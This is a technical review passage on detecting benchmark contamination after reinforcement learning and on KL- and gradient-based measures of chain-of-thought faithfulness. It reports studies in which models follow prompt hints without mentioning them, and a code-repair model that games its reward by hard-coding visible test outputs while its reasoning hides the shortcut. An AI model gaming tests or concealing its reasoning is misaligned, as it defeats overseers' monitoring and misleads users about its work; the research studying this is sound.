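Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built RL-MIA, the first benchmark for this problem, in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They added known test questions to the reinforcement learning data and checked whether detectors could identify them. Two sets of questions come from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. Half of each set, 15 questions, went into a training set of about 46,000 problems. The other two sets are synthetic logic puzzles, which cannot have appeared in pretraining. One is "Knights and Knaves", where some speakers always lie, and the other is SAT, where the task is to satisfy a logical formula. The training data included 50 puzzles of each type, and another 50 of each were held out.

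The older detectors scored the model's own responses. Besides the likelihood tests, Tao and colleagues tested Recall, which measures how an unrelated prefix changes the log-probability, and CDD, which measures how similar sampled responses are. Entropy-Noise also adds an unrelated prefix but compares entropies. The table gives the average AUROC over the four sets.

| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
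|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| CDD | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Entropy-Noise | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Self-Critique is the paper's own method. The evaluator first takes the model's greedy response to the question and records the token entropy at every position, which gives a sequence $E_1$ of length $T_1$. The evaluator then shows the model this response, asks for a different line of reasoning, and records a second sequence $E_2$ of length $T_2$. After padding the shorter sequence with zeros, the evaluator computes

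$$\text{score} = \frac{E_1 \cdot E_2}{\lVert E_1\rVert\,\lVert E_2\rVert} \times \frac{\min(T_1,T_2)}{\max(T_1,T_2)}$$

If the entropies are 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 in the first response and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 in the second, the cosine similarity is 0.74 and the length ratio is 0.75, so the score is 0.56. A high score means the model was uncertain at the same points both times. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could not leave a path that training had rewarded. Because the score compares entropies position by position, a few extra words near the start can make two nearly identical arguments look different.

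Tao and colleagues found that low entropy alone is an unreliable sign that a model trained on a question, because entropy also collapses on questions it never trained on. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps and counted short fragments of mathematical reasoning that recurred in at least half of the responses to a question. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 for seen questions and from 840 to 3,476 for unseen ones. The increase was larger for seen questions, but most of it was common to both groups. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a detector based on entropy alone reached an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.59 on four trained models. An easy question can have low entropy because there is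 one obvious way to solve it, whether or not the model has seen it.

Self-Critique depends on showing the model its first response. When Tao and colleagues asked the model for an unusual technique without showing it an earlier response to depart from, AUROC fell to near chance.

Even at face value, an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 is modest. At 0.70, an unseen question gets a higher score than a seen one in 30 percent of pairs. Suppose a model has seen 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, and the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of unseen questions would flag about 18 of the seen questions and 45 of the unseen ones. Such a test might support a suspicion about a whole benchmark, but it can't establish whether the model has seen a particular question.

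The test sets are also small. On the SAT puzzles, Tao and colleagues report 95 percent intervals of 0.56 to 0.76 for the Qwen model and 0.55 to 0.77 for the DeepSeek model. On the AIME sets, with 15 questions on each side, a score of 0.72 has an interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 under a standard approximation.

Contamination from reinforcement learning is harder to detect when the model has already seen the benchmark in pretraining. Tao and colleagues added half of the GSM8K test set, a collection of school mathematics problems widely available on the web, to the reinforcement learning data of a small Qwen model. Self-Critique scored 0.59 on the whole test set. It scored 0.88 on the 10% of questions with the weakest signs of pretraining exposure, compared with 0.54 on a random subset of the same size.

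Later studies have not consistently reproduced the main result. Zhang and colleagues retrained models on the two logic tasks following the RL-MIA design, and Self-Critique scored 0.43 to 0.54 on them, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 in the original paper. Across these and four public reasoning models, it averaged 0.51. Zhang and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some entropy sequences short. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) obtained 0.70 on one public model, Eurus, but 0.44 and 0.42 on two others, LIMR and OLMo. Self-Critique may detect a real effect in some training runs, but an evaluator cannot know in advance whether a given model came from one of them.

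### Detector scores before and after GRPO

In RL-MIA, there is no contamination signal for the likelihood tests to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, measured how reinforcement learning affects a signal that already exists. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of the questions in each of six benchmarks, with worked responses from a stronger model. They then ran ten detectors on the model before and after GRPO on other problems. The detectors scored eight of the model's own responses per question.

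The loss detector's average AUROC fell from 0.755 before GRPO to 0.613 afterwards. The average across this detector, Min-K% and a related test on the most likely tokens fell from 0.73 to 0.58. LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model, fell from 0.891 to 0.801. Some of the other detectors were near 0.5 from the start, so they had little room to fall. The model's scores on the benchmark questions remained inflated, so it had not simply forgotten them.

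Wang and colleagues also plotted the log-probabilities of the responses. GRPO raised them for both seen and unseen questions, in line with the usual fall in entropy, and the two distributions moved closer together. AUROC depends only on how the questions rank. Entropy collapse may have narrowed the gap by pushing all the log-probabilities toward their maximum, but this would explain the drop in AUROC only if it also changed the ranking.

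An ablation in the same paper suggests that the clipping rule in the training objective is another cause. GRPO reduced the loss detector's AUROC by 0.142 with clipping and by 0.022 without it. After training with RAFT++, an algorithm that trains only on correct responses, the detector's AUROC was 0.576 with clipping and 0.744 without it.

Entropy can also collapse without clipping, as it did in Jin and colleagues' experiments. If it also collapsed in Wang and colleagues' unclipped runs, then the detector still worked almost as well after a large loss of entropy. In that case, lower entropy accompanied the failure but did not cause it.

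However, each run in the ablation lasted 64 steps or ended just before the model broke down, so unclipped runs, which are more likely to become unstable, may have had less training in which to affect the detector. Recording entropy and AUROC at matched steps, with and without clipping, would better separate the two explanations.

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. It concerns the gap

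$$G = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unseen}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{seen}}[\ell]$$

where $\ell$ is the negative log-probability of a correct response. The gap starts out positive because the model is surer of its correct responses to questions it has seen. Clipping limits the influence of atypical correct responses, which are more common for unseen questions. According to the paper, ordinary correct responses then dominate the updates, $\ell$ falls faster for unseen questions and the gap closes. The derivation treats each state separately, as if there were no shared weights, and assumes that the training data include both groups of benchmark questions. In the main experiment, GRPO trained on other problems. The ablation is therefore better evidence for the role of clipping than the derivation is.

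Detectors can also fail when no reinforcement learning follows the exposure. Wang and colleagues tested reasoning models that had learned benchmark questions through supervised training on full chains of thought, and nearly all detectors scored close to 0.5. The models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind. A likelihood test works only if training affects the exact question more than similar ones, and that difference shrinks when a model generalizes well across similar questions, whatever its entropy.

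### Tests designed for reinforcement learning

Some newer detectors use the collapse itself as evidence of contamination. Zhang and colleagues sample 32 responses to a question and compute the edit distance between every pair (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text). They take each response's distance to its nearest neighbour and average the ten smallest to get the Min-kNN Distance. A low value suggests that the model saw the question in training. Because the method uses nearest neighbours, it can detect responses that cluster around several different solutions. Most training questions in their analysis had between two and four such clusters. Min-kNN Distance averaged 0.70 on the same eight models, while CDD, which is based on closeness to the single greedy response, averaged 0.47.

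Four of those models are public, and their seen questions came from their training data while the unseen ones came from AIME and other benchmarks. A detector can therefore succeed by separating questions by source or difficulty. Perplexity averaged 0.67 on these four models but only 0.53 on the four retrained ones, where seen and unseen puzzles were of the same kind. Min-kNN Distance showed a smaller gap, averaging 0.72 on the public models and 0.68 on the retrained ones, although its scores on the retrained models ranged from 0.57 to 0.80.

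Min-K% had AUROCs as low as 0.28 on the public models. On most of the eight models, the AUROCs of Min-K% and perplexity add up to almost exactly 1. The two detectors measure nearly the same thing, so one of them was probably scored with its sign reversed. An AUROC of 0.28 would then mean the same separation as 0.72, and averaging such scores with others above 0.5 makes a detector look closer to random than it is.

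Min-kNN Distance's score barely changed when Zhang and colleagues paraphrased the training questions, falling from 0.72 to 0.71 on one model. The test can therefore help an evaluator who doesn't know the exact wording a developer used, but it can't distinguish training on the benchmark's own text from training on an equivalent problem.

Liu and colleagues' method, DIBA, compares the trained model with its checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. It samples responses from both models and measures how much the success rate on a question changed and how far the token probabilities moved. A classifier, trained on questions whose status is known, combines these measurements. On four models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, DIBA reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.84, while the loss on the reference answer reached 0.56 to 0.58. The loss detector still reached only 0.50 to 0.57 when it scored the model's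 own responses against the earlier checkpoint.

DIBA's results depend heavily on how well the model could already solve the questions. On questions that both versions always solved, the AUROC was 0.49 to 0.55. All responses to such questions earn the same reward, so their advantage in GRPO is zero. On questions solved sometimes but not always, the AUROC was 0.77 to 0.94. Training ran for up to 60 passes over the data, far more exposure than in RL-MIA, and DIBA was near chance early in training. DIBA also requires the earlier checkpoint, which developers don't always release.

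In on-policy distillation, a student model generates responses and a teacher model guides it token by token. *Leaky Students* (2026) takes new responses from the student and compares their token probabilities under the student and under reference models that did not train on the question. Local differences in these probabilities reveal exposure that the loss on a fixed reference answer can miss. Log-probabilities can therefore still provide evidence of contamination after a model trains on its own responses, if the evaluator scores suitable text and has a suitable reference model.

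Gwak and colleagues leave the output distribution aside and examine the model's internal representations, the vectors that each layer computes from the text. Their method, LaRA, starts from a benchmark question and a set of similar questions. It blanks out key information in each and records how the vectors change. The first of its three measures is the size $S_0$ of the change for the original question, relative to the sizes for the similar ones:

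$$\text{RSM} = \frac{S_0 - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{std}(S)}$$

The second is the cosine between the original question's change and the average direction of change for the similar questions. The third is how much the vectors vary when the blanked question is paraphrased, again relative to the similar questions. LaRA compares all three with their typical values on questions the model is known not to have seen and averages the deviations over layers. Gwak and colleagues expect a memorized question to react more strongly to missing information and less to rewording.

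| Detector | LIMR | Eurus | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRA | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Self-Critique | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Perplexity | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

LaRA has the highest AUROC on LIMR and OLMo, but on OLMo it is barely above chance, and on Eurus both output-based tests score higher. Each AUROC is based on 30 seen and 30 unseen questions. The seen questions came from each model's training data and the unseen ones from AIME 2026, so the problem of different sources arises here too. Perplexity's AUROC of 0.73 on LIMR suggests that the two sets differ in ways unrelated to memorization.

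Dai and colleagues also examined a model's internal representations, using seen and unseen problems from the same benchmark. They trained simple classifiers to predict the tokens of the reference solution from the representations at each layer. Supervised fine-tuning improved these predictions more for seen problems than for unseen ones, by 0.042 nats in the deep layers. After RLVR the difference was 0.002 nats. This shows that internal access is not enough by itself to detect contamination that leaves no trace in the outputs. It does not refute LaRA, which measures reactions to altered questions rather than knowledge of a solution, but LaRA still needs a test with seen and unseen questions from one source.

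## KL divergence as a measure of what an answer depends on

To find out what an answer depended on, evaluators run the same model twice, once with the full input and once with part of it hidden. They measure the hidden part's influence as the KL divergence between the two answer distributions. If a model gives option B a probability of 0.9 both with and without a document, the document apparently made no difference.

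Much of this work concerns chains of thought. Developers want to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning, which works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jia and colleagues describe a typical failure. Someone adds a misleading hint to the prompt, and the model changes its answer to match, but its chain of thought stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

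### Masking the prompt or the reasoning

Jia and colleagues divide each case into a prompt $P$, a chain of thought $C$ and an answer $A$. Information from the prompt can reach the answer through the chain of thought or directly. A language model computes each token from earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, and an evaluator can block attention between chosen tokens. Blocking it from the answer to the prompt gives the distribution $p(A\mid C)$, and blocking it from the answer to the chain gives $p(A\mid P)$. The paper compares each with the unblocked distribution:

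$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid C)\big)$$

$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid P)\big)$$

DE stands for "direct effect", and a high KL-DE suggests that the answer depended on something in the prompt that the chain of thought did not supply. Nec stands for "necessity", and a high KL-Nec suggests that the answer depended on the chain. A faithful chain should therefore have a low KL-DE and a high KL-Nec. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with both the prompt and the chain, 0.85 without the prompt, and 0.3 without the chain. KL-DE is then 0.01 nats and KL-Nec is 0.79 nats.

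Two other measures use gradients instead of masks. Let $\mathcal{L}_A$ be the negative log-probability of the answer and $\mathbf{e}_t$ the embedding of token $t$, the vector that represents it as input. The norm $g_t = \lVert \partial \mathcal{L}_A/\partial \mathbf{e}_t \rVert_2$ measures how strongly a tiny change to that token would affect the loss. Jia and colleagues add up these norms separately over the prompt, the chain and the answer. With $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ for the three totals, the measures are the shares of the prompt and of the chain:

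$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

If the totals are 2, 6 and 2, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.6. The paper also measures the entropy of the answer when a separate reference model sees only the chain of thought. A low value means the chain contains enough information to determine the answer.

Masking has a weakness unrelated to entropy. A model never sees blocked attention in training, so its answer under a mask may be partly an artefact. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) blocked attention to individual sentences in a reasoning chain and measured the KL divergence at later tokens. They acknowledge that this assumes the mask does not push the model into unfamiliar behaviour. They checked the results against a method that needs no mask, in which the model rewrites its reasoning from a given sentence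 onward. The rank correlation between the two methods was positive in 19 of 20 reasoning traces but averaged only 0.20.

### KL-Nec on questions with hints

Jia and colleagues tested their measures on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, keeping only the cases where an added hint changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. By this standard, 89.4 percent of the chains from Qwen3-8B were faithful, compared with 54.3 percent from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy measure and both gradient shares also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. KL-Nec separated the two models clearly too, but it ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful, contrary to the judges.

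A likely reason is that blocking the chain of thought leaves the hint in the prompt. In these cases the hint was strong enough to change the answer, so a model may well follow it without any reasoning. KL-Nec is then close to zero, even if the model openly stated in its chain of thought that it was following the hint. KL-Nec measures whether the prompt alone would have led to the same answer, but a model can rely on its reasoning even when the prompt alone would have been enough.

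Comparing raw scores between models is also risky. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) studied a related family of scores, which measure how a classifier's output changes as an evaluator removes words. On the same data, the highest score a model could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. In a constructed example, two simple models received scores of 0.75 and 0.90 even though the explanations were perfectly correct for both. The first model scored lower because it spread its reliance over more inputs. KL-Nec may have a similar problem, since its size depends on how confident each model tends to be.

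The standard that KL-Nec failed to match is in dispute. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be an incomplete summary that still reflects the rest of the reasoning. They put chains that never mentioned an influential hint through other tests, such as replacing the whole chain with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In some models, more than half of these chains counted as faithful. Also, with only two models to rank, a measure with no validity has an even chance of ranking them correctly. These points weaken the case against KL-Nec and the case for the gradient shares equally.

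### KL-DE on a code-repair model

The failure most relevant to entropy collapse comes from another experiment in the same paper. Jia and colleagues gave Gemma3-4B buggy programs and a few visible tests, and rewarded it for passing those tests. The model learned to cheat by writing a lookup table that returns the expected output for each visible test input. It soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on hidden ones levelled off at about 32 percent. After ordinary GRPO, the chain of thought almost never mentioned the lookup table.

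The training had no KL penalty or entropy bonus to keep entropy up, and it made 16 updates per batch of responses. On a checkpoint from this experiment, KL-DE depended strongly but not monotonically on the entropy of the answer distribution. Grad-DE varied much more smoothly over the same range. Jia and colleagues conclude that large KL values may partly reflect the instability of comparing two sharply peaked distributions, and they rely mainly on the gradient shares in the rest of the paper.

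This result comes from one checkpoint in one paper, which still uses KL-DE as a secondary measure. The dependence on entropy is also not necessarily an error. A lookup table copies its test inputs from the prompt, so the model can assign each copied character a probability near 1 when the prompt is visible and a much lower one when it is hidden. Low entropy and high KL-DE would then both reflect real dependence on the prompt. A smooth curve doesn't show that Grad-DE is right, since a measure that gave every answer the same score would produce a perfectly smooth curve. Deciding between the measures would require checking both against a record of which solutions used the shortcut, at matched levels of entropy.

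### How sharpening changes the divergence

Still, there is a good mathematical reason to distrust KL here. In a made-up example, a model answering question 1 gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 with the full input, and 0.4 and 0.6 with part of it masked. The KL divergence is 0.18 nats. Raising every probability to the fifth power and rescaling sharpens both distributions, just as lowering the temperature to 0.2 would. The probabilities become 0.986 and 0.014 with the full input and 0.116 and 0.884 with the mask, and the KL divergence rises to 2.05 nats.

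On question 2, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 with the full input, and 0.7 and 0.3 with the mask. The same sharpening lowers the KL divergence from 0.12 to 0.014. The mask changes the preferred answer on question 1 but not on question 2, so sharpening moves the two distributions further apart on question 1 and closer together on question 2. Judged by KL divergence, the mask seems to matter about one and a half times as much on question 1 as on question 2 before sharpening, and more than a hundred times as much afterwards.

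Even on a single question, the divergence can rise and then fall as the power increases. On question 2, it rises to 0.14 at a power of 1.5, returns to 0.12 at a power of 2 and then falls toward zero. Sharpening alone can therefore produce a non-monotonic relation between KL and entropy, though this doesn't prove that it did so in the code-repair model.

Write $P$ for the full distribution and $Q$ for the masked one. The KL divergence splits into two terms:

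$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = -H(P) - \sum_a P(a)\log Q(a)$$

As the model becomes certain of one answer $a^*$, the entropy $H(P)$ goes to zero, and so does every term of the sum except the one for $a^*$ (unless $Q$ gives some other answer an extraordinarily small probability). What remains is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) \approx -\log Q(a^*)$$

This is the negative log probability that the masked model assigns to the full model's answer. For the two sharpened questions it is 2.15 and 0.014, close to the exact values of 2.05 and 0.014. KL-DE in a collapsed model therefore depends almost entirely on the model's predictions under the mask, a condition that training did not prepare it for.

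The surprise is 0.001 if the masked model gives $a^*$ a probability of 0.999, and 13.8 if it gives $a^*$ a probability of one in a million. If 99 questions are of the first kind and one is of the second, the mean surprise is 0.14, and the one question accounts for 99 percent of it. The median, or a count of how often the preferred answer changed, would describe such data better than the mean.

### Log-odds scores

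A common alternative measures the change in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the model's original answer. The log-odds are almost the same as the log-probability when $p$ is small, but the two differ greatly when $p$ is near 1. If $p$ falls from 0.9999 to 0.99, the log-probability falls by 0.01 and the log-odds by 4.6.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses log-odds to find which sentences of a document led a model to make a statement. It removes random sets of sentences, recomputes the probability of the original statement each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the statement's log-odds from which sentences remain. Each sentence's weight in the linear model is its score. The method uses log-odds because a linear model can predict numbers outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. The fit also favours giving weight to only a few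 sentences, so 32 rounds of removal were enough for a document of 98 sentences.

The table applies several measures to the two illustrative questions. "Fall" means the change from applying the mask, always for the answer the model preferred with the full input.

| Measure | Question 1 | Question 1, sharpened | Question 2 | Question 2, sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.18 | 2.05 | 0.12 | 0.014 |
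| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.046 | 0.47 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fall in probability | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.25 | 6.26 | 1.35 | 6.75 |
| Fall in log-odds, relative to the full input | 148% | 148% | 61% | 61% |

Sharpening multiplies every fall in log-odds by the same factor, five here, so the order of the two questions stays the same. Log-odds can therefore rank the parts of an input within one model. Comparing models can still mislead, because the sharpened model appears to depend five times as much on the same evidence.

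Dividing by the log-odds with the full input removes this factor. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do something similar. They corrupt one step of a chain of thought, cut off the steps after it, and measure the margin $\text{LD}$ between the scores of the best correct answer token and the best incorrect one:

$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|}\times 100$$

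On school mathematics problems, two of their three models had values above 96, so corrupting a step removed nearly all of the margin. On a logic task, Gemma-2-9B was right 99 percent of the time but had a value of −52.5, so it became more confident in the right answer when its reasoning contained an error. High accuracy therefore does not show that a model uses its reasoning. Ye and colleagues did not test models before and after reinforcement learning, so only the algebra supports the claim that the measure resists entropy collapse.

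Dividing by the clean margin makes the measure most erratic when the model is unsure, whereas KL is stable in those cases. For example, if the correct answer has a probability of 0.505 against a single rival, the clean margin is 0.02, and a corrupted margin of −0.4 gives a value of 2,100.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that change a model's internal activity, recommends computing several measures and, where they disagree, trusting the difference between the scores of two answers most. It describes KL as a good choice when the whole output distribution matters and not just one task.

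Whether log-odds are the right measure depends on the purpose. If hiding a hint lowers an answer's probability from 0.99999999 to 0.9999, the log-odds fall by 9.2, but no user would notice a difference. The drop is evidence that the hint played a part in the model's internal computation, which is useful to someone studying that computation, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the hint decides the answer, since the effect on the answer is negligible.

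### Bounded divergences

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a relative of KL that cannot grow without limit. It compares each distribution with their average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove one sentence of a document at a time, add up the divergence over the tokens of the response, and treat the sentence with the highest total as the source. This method picked the sentence that human annotators had marked as evidence about 10.7 percent more often, on average, than earlier methods did. It also did better than KL, which, as Li and colleagues point out, becomes very large when the shortened document makes a token almost impossible. However, the annotators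 marked a sentence that supports the answer, which may not be the one that caused the model to give it.

The upper limit prevents one question from dominating an average, but sharpening still changes the scores. In the table, the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises tenfold on question 1 and falls to less than a sixth of its original value on question 2. Li and colleagues suggest concluding that the model did not use the document if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. Question 2 scores 0.047 bits before sharpening and 0.007 after it. Under this rule, a model that became more confident would appear to have stopped using its evidence, even though the evidence moves its log-odds more than before.

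### Gradient shares

Gradients become very small when a model is certain, which might seem to rule them out for collapsed models. The shares that Jia and colleagues use avoid the problem in the simplest case. For an answer of one token with probability $p$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mathbf{e}_t}(-\log p) = -(1-p)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \mathbf{e}_t}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives this relation for a different use, tracing a model's outputs to its training data. The factor $1-p$ shrinks every gradient as the model becomes certain. It is the same for all input tokens, so it cancels between the numerator and denominator of Grad-DE. If $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.9999 and nothing else changes, all the gradients become a thousand times smaller and the shares stay the same.

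For longer answers, the cancellation is not exact because each answer token has its own factor. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a thousand times the weight of one at 0.9999. In a program of several hundred tokens, Grad-DE may mostly reflect the few tokens with lower probabilities, perhaps those in a variable name. Using log-odds as the loss for each token would remove these unequal weights.

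Rounding errors can also distort the shares, because each share is one very small number divided by another. The same errors would be too small to matter in an ordinary gradient.

Gradients can also be small for reasons other than certainty in the output. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) found gradients too small to interpret in an older type of language model. When that model predicted the word "than", the ordinary gradient gave the preceding word "more" a slightly negative influence. Averaging the gradients over a series of inputs, from a blank one to the real one, attributed the prediction to "more". Converting the ordinary gradients to shares would have made them larger but no more accurate. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) likewise distinguishes saturation inside the network from the saturation that the final probabilities add.

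A gradient also describes only tiny changes, while masking removes part of the input. If removing a hint would change the answer but small changes to the hint would not, the gradient can miss the dependence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a gradient norm much like $g_t$ for finding the sentences whose removal makes a statement less likely. Their method, *ContextCite*, matched or beat the gradient norm for both models on all three datasets in the main comparison.

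Length also affects Grad-DE and Grad-Nec, because both add up the norms of all tokens. If every token has the same norm and we ignore the answer tokens, 100 prompt tokens and 300 reasoning tokens give a Grad-Nec of 0.75. With 900 reasoning tokens it is 0.90, although no token has become more important. Reinforcement learning often changes the length of a chain of thought, so an evaluator should compare shares at similar lengths or use the average norm per token.

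The best support for Grad-DE comes from the code-repair experiment. It compares versions of one model on one task, which makes it better evidence than the ranking of two models on GPQA. Jia and colleagues tried four changes to the GRPO update, all meant to make answers depend more on the chain of thought. Three of them lowered Grad-DE compared with ordinary GRPO and also made the model write out its lookup table in the chain much more often. The fourth did neither. The pattern was similar in a 12-billion-parameter model.

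### Borrowing another model's probabilities

An evaluator can also compute the KL measures with a reference model that has not collapsed. The reference model computes the probabilities from the text of the evaluated model's prompt, chain of thought and answer, so this works even if the evaluated model's weights are secret. In an experiment with arithmetic problems and hints, both KL-DE and its reference-model version generally separated ordinary GRPO from the four modified updates, so KL-DE still has some use after reinforcement learning.

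However, the result describes how the reference model uses the text. Jia and colleagues explain that this can make KL-Nec misleading. The score is low if the reference model can solve the problem from the prompt alone, even when the evaluated model needed its reasoning. It is high if the reference model relies heavily on the chain, even when the evaluated model settled on its answer first and made up the reasoning afterwards. A reference model is better suited to measuring whether a chain contains enough information for the answer, because that depends on the text itself.

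### Changing the input and observing the answer

An evaluator can also change the text instead of masking attention, and let the model respond normally. Zaman and Srivastava do this to separate a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the chain of thought. They first have the model write one chain with the hint and one without it. To measure the direct effect, they add the hint to the prompt but keep the chain written without it, and record how much the probability of the hinted answer rises. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out of the prompt and insert the chain written with it. In three small models, when the hint was a professor's suggestion, chains that never mentioned it still carried some of its effect to the answer.

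These effects are differences in probability, so they are bounded. In a collapsed model they tend toward zero or one, as the third row of the table shows, and the measured effect of a weak influence disappears.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure a reasoning step by how much it changes the chance that the model will reach its original final answer. They estimate this chance from 50 new continuations sampled before the step and 50 sampled after it. They object that KL doesn't show whether a step raises or lowers this chance, and that it counts movement among irrelevant answers. For example, if the final answer keeps a probability of 0.5 while two wrong answers swap their probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.42 nats, more than twice the value for question 1 before sharpening.

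Their measure has the opposite problem in a nearly deterministic model, where no step appears to matter. Du and colleagues asked a small reasoning model to judge 100 everyday moral conflicts, with and without a cue that suggested an answer. Without the cue, 58 percent of responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the expected answer. With it, only 15 percent did, because the answer was usually fixed from the start. The low figure is informative in this case, but a logically necessary step can also score zero if the model would have written something equivalent in every continuation.

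To avoid such cases, Bogdan and colleagues selected ten mathematics problems that their model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and ignored every sentence after the point where more than 98 percent of continuations gave the same answer. KL is a reasonable measure under these conditions, but few problems would meet them for a model whose answers have collapsed.

Changing the text does not help if the evaluator then goes back to KL to measure the result. In the arithmetic experiment, Jia and colleagues alter the hint's value either in the prompt or in the chain of thought and compare the two shifts:

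$$\frac{\text{KL}_{\text{CoT}} - \text{KL}_{\text{prompt}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{CoT}} + \text{KL}_{\text{prompt}}}$$

The score runs from −1, when the answer depends only on the prompt, to 1, when it depends only on the chain. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.4 after the change to the chain and to 0.7 after the change to the prompt. The score is 0.65. Sharpening all three distributions as before raises the score to 0.99. The sign is still right, but a score this close to 1 suggests that the prompt hardly matters.

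The simplest behavioural check uses no probabilities. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 other problems. They counted how often the model followed a hint and how often its reasoning disclosed this. With ordinary GRPO, the model disclosed its use of hints less and less as training went on. With one of the modified updates, it followed wrong hints about as often, but its reasoning usually still disclosed this.

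Entropy collapse cannot distort such counts in the way it distorts KL, but the counts miss any influence too weak to change the answer. They also depend on how the evaluator decides whether a chain acknowledges a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer, and got three different faithfulness rates. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the rate was 69.7 percent with one language model as judge and 82.6 percent with a combination of keyword rules and another model. For hints that encourage the model to agree with someone's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 points, more than the gap between the two models on GPQA.

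## Comparing the trained model with its base model

To measure how much reinforcement learning changed a model, evaluators often compute the KL divergence between its output distribution and the base model's. The evaluator gives both models the same prompt and preceding text, then compares their next-token distributions, whereas the masking experiments ran one model on two inputs. Over whole responses, the KL divergence equals the expected sum of these per-token values, so 0.001 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 5,000 tokens.

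Per-token KL can also measure how far training has moved a model. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) plots safety and helpfulness scores after fine-tuning against the per-token KL from the model before fine-tuning. Both scores fell as KL grew, and most training settings stayed at or below 0.3 nats.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Training on a new task can damage a model's older skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings and tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO models had forgotten less. KL from the base model, measured only on the new task, predicted the forgetting under both methods. A quadratic fit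 had $R^2 = 0.71$.

The relation was tighter in a small image classifier, which the researchers could train to convergence with many different settings. The old task was to recognize clothing, and the new one was to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{trained})$ predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for the divergence in the opposite direction and 0.80 for total variation, a bounded distance. Measures of how far the weights moved reached at most 0.58. The researchers also ran an experiment that gives better evidence than a correlation. For each image, they computed the fully correct labelling closest to the base model, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

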